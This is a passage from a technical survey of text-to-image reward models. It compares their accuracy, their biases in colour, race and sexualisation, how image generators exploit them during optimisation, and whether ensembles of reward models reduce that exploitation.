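| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.6 | – |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.7 | 76.3 |

*HPSv3++* (2026) has the highest accuracy on both tests. Its new dataset has 212,000 comparisons of images from a single strong generator, Qwen-Image. Annotators judged prompt faithfulness and aesthetic quality separately instead of combining them into one ranking. Comparing images from the same generator is also closer to best-of-n and GRPO, where a reward model has to distinguish between similar images made from the same prompt.

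HPSv3++ was trained in two stages. The first stage trained HPSv3 on the new comparisons and removed the part of each update that conflicted with what it had learned from HPDv3. The second stage added unlabeled images from generators of different quality and from different points in reinforcement learning, and trained the model to spread out its scores within each group. This stage also let the score depend on an estimate of the generator's capability and on how far reinforcement learning had progressed.

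The first stage didn't improve accuracy on HPDv3, which was 76.5% afterwards compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. The second stage raised it to 86.7%, a surprisingly large gain given that this stage trained only small parts of the model. One possible reason is that HPDv3 mostly compares images from different generators, so a model that estimates the generator's quality can often guess the winner. But when the researchers pretrained the capability estimate to identify generators and then froze it, accuracy reached only 77.8%, which counts against this explanation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the second-stage labels come from HPDv3 or the new dataset. The 5.5-point gain on GenAI-Bench is probably a better guide to the improvement on unfamiliar data.

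HPSv3++ also scores 79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for prompt faithfulness on its own test sets. These figures are probably too high, because the test sets leave out every comparison where both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with the human label, about 30% of the total. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been real preferences that are hard for models to predict.

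DiT-Reward and DiNa-LRM use an image generator as their backbone. Most modern generators work on latents, compressed versions of images that a separate decoder turns into pixels. A reward model built from the same generator can score the latent without decoding it, and starts with whatever the generator has learned about making images.

DiT-Reward, by Yang and colleagues, passes an image's latent and the prompt through the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, first adding a little noise to the latent because the generator was designed for noisy input. It averages the image features from four of the generator's 38 layers, and a small network turns them into a score. Trained on the same data as HPSv3, DiT-Reward beats it on four test sets, but by only 0.2 to 1.6 points.

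With the generator frozen and only the small network trained, accuracy was 72.3% on HPDv3, higher than for any of the 2023 models. On the ImageReward test set, it was 57.5%, about the same as CLIP without any preference training. The generator's features evidently help with modern images but don't transfer well to the choices of ImageReward's annotators unless the whole model is trained.

Liu and colleagues train DiNa-LRM on latents that range from noise-free to almost pure noise. People's choices are harder to predict from noisier images, so the training rule lowers the win probability for a given score difference as noise increases. A difference of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring image a 92% chance of winning without noise, but 60% at a noise level of 0.4. DiNa-LRM's accuracy across four test sets averaged 71.5% with one noise level and 72.5% with three combined, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3.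 *DRM* (2026) also builds a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trains it on noisy latents.

The main attraction of latent reward models is their efficiency. DiT-Reward takes 54 milliseconds to score a latent, while HPSv3 takes 89 to score the finished image. Training a generator through the reward's gradient takes about half as much peak memory with DiNa-LRM as with HPSv3. These advantages disappear when the images come from a generator with different latents. DiT-Reward then takes 154 milliseconds per image and uses 27 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for HPSv3.

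### What a single average preference leaves out

All the models discussed so far give an image the same score for everybody. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They took 631 Pick-a-Pic users with at least 61 comparisons each, held out 50 comparisons per user for testing, and learned each user's taste from the rest.

Their model first gives every image 50 scores for visual qualities. To find suitable qualities, a vision-language model labelled 50,000 images with 512 attributes, such as art style, colours and mood, and a second network compressed these to 50 dimensions. A user's reward is a weighted sum:

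reward for user u = (G + b_u) · s(prompt, image),

where s holds the 50 scores, G holds weights shared by everyone and b_u holds the user's own deviations from them. Training fits the weights with the usual pairwise loss and penalises large deviations, so a user with few comparisons stays close to the average.

The model predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices with personal weights and 69.5% with one set of weights for everyone, so personal weights removed about a quarter of the errors. Some of what looks like random disagreement between people is therefore consistent personal taste, and the limits calculated from agreement rates apply only to models that score an image the same way for everyone.

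The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in all four groups of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training comparisons. A few dozen choices from one artist or client may therefore be enough to adapt a reward model to them. The gain for new prompts could be smaller. Comparisons for the same prompt often share an image, and Bai and colleagues don't say whether they kept these comparisons together when they split the data.

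Average scores can also miss an improvement that matters to one person. Bai and colleagues used each user's reward to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, given a profile of the user's earlier choices, chose the personalised image over the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. PickScore rated the personalised image higher only 47.6% of the time, and HPS 52.0%. The users didn't judge these images, so the 63.0% is weaker evidence than the results on their recorded choices. But it would be a mistake to reject a personalised generator because its PickScore hasn't risen.

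### When the 2023 models are still worth using

HPSv3 or a newer model is the better default for comparing current generators. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023, correctly predict only 59% to 66% of the human choices in HPDv3, and ImageReward is slightly less accurate than the aesthetic predictor (59.9%).

PickScore has the strongest case for continued use. It is nearly as accurate as HPSv3 on GenAI-Bench and apparently more accurate on Pick-a-Pic, so it suits applications in which ordinary users judge images for their own prompts. It also needs far fewer computing resources. It has about a billion parameters, and its 16-bit weights take up roughly 2 GB of memory, while HPSv3 needs 16 GB in use. This helps when scoring millions of images or working with a small graphics card.

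HPSv2 is still useful for comparisons with published results, if the version matches, and for telling weak generators from good ones. ImageReward is harder to justify as the only metric because it has the lowest accuracy of the three on every test set except its own, where HPSv2 is equally accurate and PickScore is only about 2 points behind.

An older model can also serve as a held-out check on a newer one. Liu and colleagues trained a generator with DiNa-LRM as the reward and tracked its PickScore, which was not used in training. PickScore rose along with the reward early in training, which suggests that the generator wasn't merely exploiting DiNa-LRM. For a held-out check, a backbone and training data that differ from the reward model's can matter more than the highest accuracy.

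## What each model favours and how generators exploit it

Optimising a generator against a reward model can magnify the model's small biases. A slight bias towards bright colours may barely reduce a reward model's accuracy, but it pushes every image towards brighter colours at every training step.

### Colour, brightness and style

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of nine reward models on inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates and paired the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring image more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. GPT-4 rated the trained generators' pictures for brightness, complexity of composition and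 vividness of colour.

| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 led to brighter, busier and more colourful pictures than PickScore did, especially with BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid and became garish. GPT-4's overall rating of BrushNet rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore but only to 79.9 with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, so the same bias could help there, and HPSv2 did slightly better than PickScore (84.7 against 84.2).

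Yuan and colleagues trace the difference to the training data. In 1,000 pairs from HPD v2, GPT-4 rated the preferred image 4.1 points higher for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition than the rejected one. In Pick-a-Pic the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. Differences this small suggest that Pick-a-Pic's users were indifferent to both qualities, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that PickScore favours the opposite of what HPSv2 does. HPD v2's workers may not have cared about vividness either, since their pairs came from generators of very different quality and the better generators may also have made more colourful pictures.

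Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, also describe reddish tones under HPSv2, purple images under PickScore and overexposed areas under ImageReward. These effects probably vary with the generator and the training run, so comparing a trained generator's images with its earlier ones is safer than looking for a particular colour.

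The newer HPSv3 also has such biases. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example where the prompt asks for a black-and-white image and HPSv3 scores a colour version higher. Training on HPSv3 passed this behaviour on, and in most of the settings trained, the win rate judged by HPSv3 rose while the win rate judged by Gemini fell. *HPSv3* reports less hacking with its model than with the three 2023 models when each was used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations.

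### Richly detailed images

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP undervalue detailed, attractive pictures. A prompt such as "a cat on a rooftop" covers little of what a good picture shows, which may include evening light, wet tiles and a city in the distance. They split the information in an image v, given a text t, into two parts:

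I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t).

The first part is what the image shares with the text, and the second is everything else in the image. They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v)).

Extra detail increases I(v), which lowers the score unless the shared information grows enough to compensate. For a prompt with 10 units of information, a plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared with the prompt, scores 8/√(10 × 16) = 0.63. A richer image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√(10 × 36) = 0.47, although it shows more of the prompt's content.

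This formula is an analogy, since a cosine between learned vectors doesn't measure information in this sense. The intuition is still reasonable, because CLIP scales every image vector to length 1, so larger components for features unrelated to the prompt mean smaller components for related ones. Preference training can offset this by giving the unrelated features a positive weight.

Ba and colleagues tested the idea by generating images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from short prompts and then from versions that a language model had expanded.

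| Score | Short prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The three preference models' scores barely changed. PickScore's difference of 0.022 amounts to a predicted 50.5% preference for the plainer images. The small drops may be correct in some cases, because an expanded prompt can lead the generator to change or omit something specified in the short prompt.

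A second test gave different results. For each of 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, Ba and colleagues took the pair of images that a user had judged and added a third, which a newer generator had made from an expanded prompt. PickScore ranked this third image above the user's favourite 75.4% of the time and HPSv2 71.6%, compared with 58.0% for ImageReward and 52.8% for CLIP. The criticism that these models undervalue detail therefore applies much more to CLIP and ImageReward than to PickScore or HPSv2.

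Their replacement is the ICT score, short for "image-contained-text", which measures how much of the text the image contains. They fine-tune CLIP to reproduce target labels. The new, detailed image gets a label of 1 for both the short and the expanded prompt. For the short prompt, the other two images get

min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1),

where θ is a threshold, and the rejected image's label can't exceed the preferred one's. For the expanded prompt, they multiply these labels by the similarity of the two prompts. Because of the cap at 1, extra detail costs nothing once an image covers the text. A second model, HP, reads only the image and learns to rank the three by quality. Multiplying the two outputs gives ICT-HP.

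ICT-HP's average accuracy was 88.8%, against 79.0% for PickScore, but its entire lead comes from comparisons that include a new image, all of which it got right. The labels always rank the new image first, so a model can do well by recognising the look of newer generators. On the pairs that users had judged, ICT-HP scored 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%. The fixed label of 1 also means that ICT isn't trained to detect when a detailed image leaves out part of the prompt.

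The user study is better evidence for the new scores. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained on ICT-HP to the original 67.3% of the time, and to a version trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time. PickScore training had also lowered the generator's score on GenEval from 0.69 to 0.66, mostly because of wrong colours. GenEval tests objects, counts, colours and positions. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) likewise found that optimising PickScore tended to reduce image quality.

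### Sexualised images

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how optimising for reward models changes pictures of people. It applies ReNO to three generators that make an image in a single step. ReNO leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise by following the reward's gradient, so comparing the first image with the last shows what the reward favours.

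The prompts for this experiment named the subject's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A classifier then labelled each image neutral, low, medium or high, and every label except neutral counted as "not safe for work".

With PickScore, the rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The rate includes images classed as "low", so the rise doesn't mean that 19 in every 100 images of women became explicit. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

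The most likely cause is Pick-a-Pic, whose users could choose sexual images and were not told to mark them down. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that models fine-tuned on PickScore may produce more of these images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. By contrast, the HPD v2 prompts were cleaned with ChatGPT, which removed some of this content. Abdel Magid and colleagues also cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, which matters to anyone planning to download or share its images.

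### Changes in apparent race and gender

Another experiment used prompts that left race and gender open, such as "A photo of a doctor". Generators tend to return a narrow range of people for these prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian female doctor from the neutral prompt, and then optimised that noise. They classified the results by comparing each image's CLIP vector with average vectors for people of known race and gender in the Chicago Face Database.

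The table shows the percentage of images classified as White after optimisation, by the class of the starting image.

| Reward | Asian (147 images) | Black (461) | Latino (78) | White (1,114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
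| Neutral baseline | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

The baseline, which rewards fine detail and uses no human data, still turned about 20% of the non-White images into White ones, averaged over the three groups. Some of the change must therefore come from the generator or from classification errors. PickScore averaged 21%, about the same as the baseline, while ImageReward averaged 76% and HPSv2 averaged 89%.

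When the reward was minimised instead of maximised, the share of Black subjects classified as White fell to 21% for ImageReward and 24% for HPSv2, so the unusual starting noise is unlikely to explain the effect. PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone but gave different results, which suggests that the bias comes mostly from the preference data.

Gender shifted as well. Optimising ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images classified as female into ones classified as male.

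Some of the bias is present without any optimisation. In tests on sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the score gap between women and men tended to follow the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. The images in a set also differed in small ways, such as earrings or background, but the pattern held across several datasets. Using these models only to filter images or pick the best of a batch can therefore still make the selection less diverse.

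### Distorted structure

Hong and colleagues compared what different kinds of reward do to the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token, in four ways:

- on HPSv2
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
- on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- on HPSv2 and the detector together.

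Each reward used alone raised its own score but harmed something else. HPSv2 produced saturated colours and striking backgrounds but made the generator worse at showing the right objects. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes built around one central object, with lower aesthetic and preference scores. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

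All four runs produced structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The test on 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, which counts a tie as half a correct answer, helps to explain why.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
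| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

In most pairs, the detector gave both images the same score, so avoiding the fault did not raise the generator's reward. In the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it was right 46 times. The aesthetic predictor favoured the faulty image more often than chance would explain, so optimising it could encourage such faults.

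ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unintentional artifacts and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

An automatic procedure rewrites the question, using examples that the model gets wrong with the current wording. The model gets no further training. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images. If any of them were also in the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is overstated.

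A fairer test is whether the addition improves a trained generator according to a different judge. The WISE benchmark uses prompts that require some knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates the images, and the total score is weighted 70% for consistency with the prompt's meaning, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics. The table gives the totals for Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters.

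| Training reward | 1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Training on HPSv2 improved the small generator but made the large one worse. The large generator's aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency fell slightly. A weak generator can apparently gain more than it loses from a flawed reward because its pictures need so much improvement. A reward that worked well on an old generator may therefore make a newer one worse.

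ArtifactReward raised the total in every setting. Realism improved most for the seven-billion-parameter generator trained with HPSv2, from 0.47 to 0.66. Aesthetics dropped from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

### Loss of variety

A generator can also exploit a reward by making nearly the same kind of picture every time. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. To measure it, they wrote 3,200 prompts, 800 each for variety in faces, artistic styles, layouts, and photographic qualities such as lighting. They then trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, using several methods, including their own, D²-Align.

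| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Style coverage | Spread of layouts | Photographic variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPSv2.1 score but lost the most variety, with style coverage falling by three quarters. Each prompt specified a feature to include, so the loss of variety is also a failure to follow instructions. The trained generators produced the same look even when prompted for a dark or black-and-white picture. Their GenEval scores also fell, from 0.66 to 0.52 for both GRPO methods.

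Part of the problem is the goal of maximising the average reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that, with no other constraint, the best solution is to make only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The reason is simple. If p(x) is the chance of making image x, the average reward is

Σ p(x) r(x),

and no average can exceed its largest term. A perfect reward model would lead to the same collapse.

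A penalty for drifting from the original generator prevents this. With a standard penalty of strength β, the best solution becomes

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is the original generator's chance of making the image. If β is 1, scoring 1 point higher makes an image 2.7 times as likely, relative to another, as it was before. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and little variety survives.

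This explains why different seeds can give the same picture for one prompt, but not why pictures for different prompts start to look alike, since each prompt could have its own highest-scoring image. Similarity across prompts probably requires a reward bias that applies to all of them, such as a bonus for smooth, glossy surfaces.

D²-Align tries to remove the shared bias. HPSv2.1 compares an image vector with a text vector e. D²-Align learns a single vector b and, apart from some rescaling, replaces e with e + 2b for every prompt. The first stage keeps the generator fixed and learns the b that gives its images the highest scores. The second stage keeps b fixed and trains the generator on the corrected score. Chen and colleagues describe b as a correction for the reward model's bias. A plausible reason it works is that b moves the text vector towards the look of the original generator's images,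 so the score rises less when the generator departs from that look.

D²-Align kept more variety than the original generator on all four measures, and its GenEval score fell only to 0.64. The same team designed the method and the variety benchmark, so a test on another team's benchmark would be more convincing.

### Selection compared with gradients

Xu and colleagues found an early sign of trouble when they compared ways of improving Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward. One method, RAFT, repeatedly generates images and fine-tunes the generator on those with the highest scores. Human judges preferred its images to the original generator's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient, reached 58.8%.

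Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's falling win rate to overfitting and the limited quality of the generated training images. The result doesn't show that training with a reward model's gradients is safer than training on images selected by its scores, because ReFL also included a loss on real captioned images, which limited how far the generator changed, and the later RAFT rounds involved more training. The falling win rate may also have nothing to do with ImageReward's biases, since a generator trained on its own images can amplify its own mistakes.

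In theory, a single round of selection should be the hardest to exploit. Best-of-n can only return an image that the generator happened to make, so

P(best-of-n returns x) ≤ n × p₀(x).

If a generator makes some strange, high-scoring image once in a million attempts, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000. Repeated rounds of selection and training weaken this limit. If the generator learns to reproduce each round's selected images exactly, three rounds of best-of-10 could make an image up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as before.

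Following the reward model's gradient may lead to images that the generator would practically never have made, because the gradient gives the exact change to each pixel that raises the score fastest. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a classifier, and a reward model is open to the same attack. In *MIRA* (2025), an earlier method optimised the starting noise for brightness while the prompt asked for a black animal, and after 50 steps the picture was almost entirely white.

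Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for this weakness in HPSv2. They define sharpness as how far the score can fall when an image changes slightly:

sharpness = average of [r(x) − lowest r within a small distance of x].

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained through HPSv2's gradient, higher sharpness went with lower PickScores (correlation −0.80) and lower ImageReward scores (−0.67). This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. A more informative test took the gradient at a slightly altered image with a lower score and made a similar change to the generator's weights, so that a gain counted only if it survived small changes. The other reward scores then improved along with HPSv2.1, whereas ordinary gradient training had lowered them.

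However, a generator can exploit a reward model without using its gradients. Yuan and colleagues trained only with DPO on images selected by HPSv2. As they gave HPSv2 more candidates or trained on more pairs, the other reward models' scores kept rising, but GPT-4's rating eventually fell sharply.

Shen and colleagues provide the closest comparison between gradient training and GRPO. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 separately with ReFL, DRaFT-LV (another gradient method) and DanceGRPO. Annotators rated images for 500 prompts, and the last three columns show the percentage rated "excellent".

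| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

The first three trained versions gained about the same reward, and people liked all of them less than the original. DanceGRPO did no better than the gradient methods, but it needed 480 GPU-hours, compared with 16 to 24 for them. One practical danger of gradient methods is therefore that they exploit the reward model's flaws sooner.

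SRPO, Shen and colleagues' own method, also follows the gradient. It scores each image twice, once with a desired quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. With text vectors t₁ and t₂ and image vector v, the reward is proportional to

v · t₁ − v · t₂ = v · (t₁ − t₂).

SRPO's reward is the difference between an image's scores under two prompts, so any bonus the image would get regardless of prompt cancels out. People rated far more of SRPO's images as excellent, yet its HPSv2.1 score didn't rise. Access to the reward model's gradient therefore doesn't have to cause reward hacking if the reward is better designed.

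The choice of which denoising steps to train also matters. When Shen and colleagues trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels, annotators found many more images that were too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. By then the layout is fixed, and colour and texture are the easiest things left to change. ReFL and DRaFT-LV both train on late steps, which may explain some of the damage that people attribute to gradients in general.

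None of these studies had people compare images from best-of-n, GRPO and gradient training at the same reward. There is good human evidence for single-round selection, though. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to choose from sets of up to 64 images, and annotators preferred its choices to random ones 77.1% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues also found a clear preference for the image PickScore chose from 100. For anyone able to generate the extra images, this is the safest way to use a 2023 reward model, but it does not correct biases that already affect ordinary scores, such as the higher ranking of White faces.

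## Whether combining reward models reduces exploitation

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. A bad image should then get a high combined score only if several models overrate it, which is less likely when their errors are weakly correlated. For example, HPSv2 may overrate a garish picture, but the combined score will rise less if PickScore doesn't overrate it too.

### A toy case

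Suppose a generator makes 100 images for a prompt. Each image has a true quality q, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model scores each image q + e, where the error e also has variance 1 and is unrelated to q. The user keeps the image with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so a perfect reward model would yield an average true quality of 2.51. With the error added, the scores have a variance of 2 and the top score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of that variance comes from quality, so quality accounts for half of the top score on average, and the kept image has an average true quality of 1.77.

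Now average the scores of k models. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the averaged error has variance

v = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k,

and the kept image has an average true quality of 2.51 / √(1 + v).

| Models averaged | Correlation of errors | Variance of averaged error | True quality of the kept image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.82 |
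| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.17 |

Two models with independent errors do better than any number of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, so adding a different kind of model helps much more than adding more of the same kind.

The new model also has to measure image quality. If its score has the same spread as the first model's but is unrelated to quality, averaging the two lowers the kept image's quality from 1.77 to 1.25. Giving the new score less weight would reduce this loss.

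It isn't clear how strongly the errors of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are correlated. Sharing a backbone probably makes the errors of PickScore and HPSv2 more alike, but models with different backbones can also share errors. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiments, optimising either ImageReward or HPSv2, which have different backbones, turned most images of non-White people into images classified as White. Averaging these two scores would preserve the bias, while adding PickScore, which showed little of it, would dilute it.

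### Where the toy case misleads

In the toy case, choosing from more images always improves true quality. Keeping the best of 10,000 images instead of 100 raises it from 1.77 to 2.72, even with a single flawed model. The errors follow a normal distribution and are never very large, so quality can't fall as the score rises, as it can in some reward hacking. Real reward models can make much larger errors on unusual images, and a strong optimiser finds those images.

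Suppose one image in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 10 points to the score a reward model gives it. A batch of 100 images contains such an image about 10% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 63% of the time. When a batch contains one, that image almost always gets the highest score, although on average it is no better than a random image.

Averaging in a second model that doesn't reward the quirk reduces the bonus to 5 points. But the best of 100 ordinary images has a combined score of only about 3.1 on average, so the quirky image usually still scores highest. If the second model has a rare quirk of its own, there are twice as many quirky images for the search to find.

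Averaging the models' scores can give a poor image a high combined score if just one model overrates it by a large amount. Taking the lowest score avoids this because every model would have to overrate the image, but one model that underrates a good image can then give it a low combined score.

A correlation measured on ordinary images also doesn't show how the errors behave at the extremes. A gradient-based optimiser follows the gradient of the combined score, so it can reach images that all the models overrate. The toy case is therefore a reasonable guide to best-of-n with a modest n, but a poor one to a long training run.

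### What language-model research found

Coste, Anwar and colleagues had already tested ensembles on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained several reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Either method nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning.

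*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results. Ensembles worked better when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake, which a penalty for disagreement can't catch.

By this standard, PickScore and HPSv2 make a weak pair because they share a backbone, and ImageReward is a better partner for either. However, PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on different data, so their errors may differ more than those of two models that differ only in random seed.

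### Four rewards in ReNO

*ReNO* optimises a generator's starting noise for a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score, using 50 steps per image. It also tests all 15 combinations of these rewards with the one-step generator SD-Turbo.

The table shows some of the results. The colour, shape and texture columns come from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether each object in an image has the attributes the prompt gives it. The last column is the score from LAION's aesthetic predictor.

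| Rewards optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP score | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore + HPSv2.1 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.677 | 5.776 |
| HPSv2.1 + ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
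| PickScore + HPSv2.1 + ImageReward | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

ImageReward alone achieved 95% of the four-reward ensemble's gain in colour, but it lowered the aesthetic score. Adding HPSv2.1 left colour unchanged and raised the aesthetic score above its starting value. The other two rewards added little to this pair. Combining PickScore and HPSv2.1 also improved little on using either alone, as expected from their shared backbone.

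ImageReward's lead in the first three columns may be inflated. T2I-CompBench measures these attributes by asking a version of BLIP questions about the image, and ImageReward is built on the same kind of model. If BLIP tends to mistake grey cups for blue ones, the benchmark may reward the same mistake that ImageReward does. The four-reward ensemble also raised SD-Turbo's score on GenEval, which uses an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62. But *ReNO* gives no GenEval scores for the individual rewards, so it isn't clear whether ImageReward contributed most of that gain too.

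ImageReward also has about 60% of the total weight after adjusting for each score's typical range, which helps explain why the four-reward results resemble those for ImageReward alone.

In another test, the researchers left out one reward, optimised the other three and measured how often the missing one improved.

| Reward left out | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo | PixArt-α DMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 80.4% | 74.2% | 95.1% |
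| PickScore | 91.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 94.7% | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageReward | 90.3% | 81.0% | 88.7% |

The ImageReward row is the most informative because the other three scores all use CLIP ViT-H/14. ImageReward scores rose for 81% to 90% of the images, so most of the gains were not specific to that backbone. The researchers suggest that PickScore and HPSv2.1 track each other more closely than the other scores do because their backbones are similar. But the CLIP score uses the same backbone, so preference training probably also contributes to the closer match.

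Agreement between the rewards still didn't guarantee prompt faithfulness. After optimisation, PixArt-α DMD had the highest PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores of the three generators and tied for the highest CLIP score. But its GenEval score was the lowest, at 0.59, compared with 0.62 for SD-Turbo and 0.65 for SDXL-Turbo. The reward models may have correctly predicted that people would like its pictures, but all four scores would mislead someone looking for the generator that followed prompts best.

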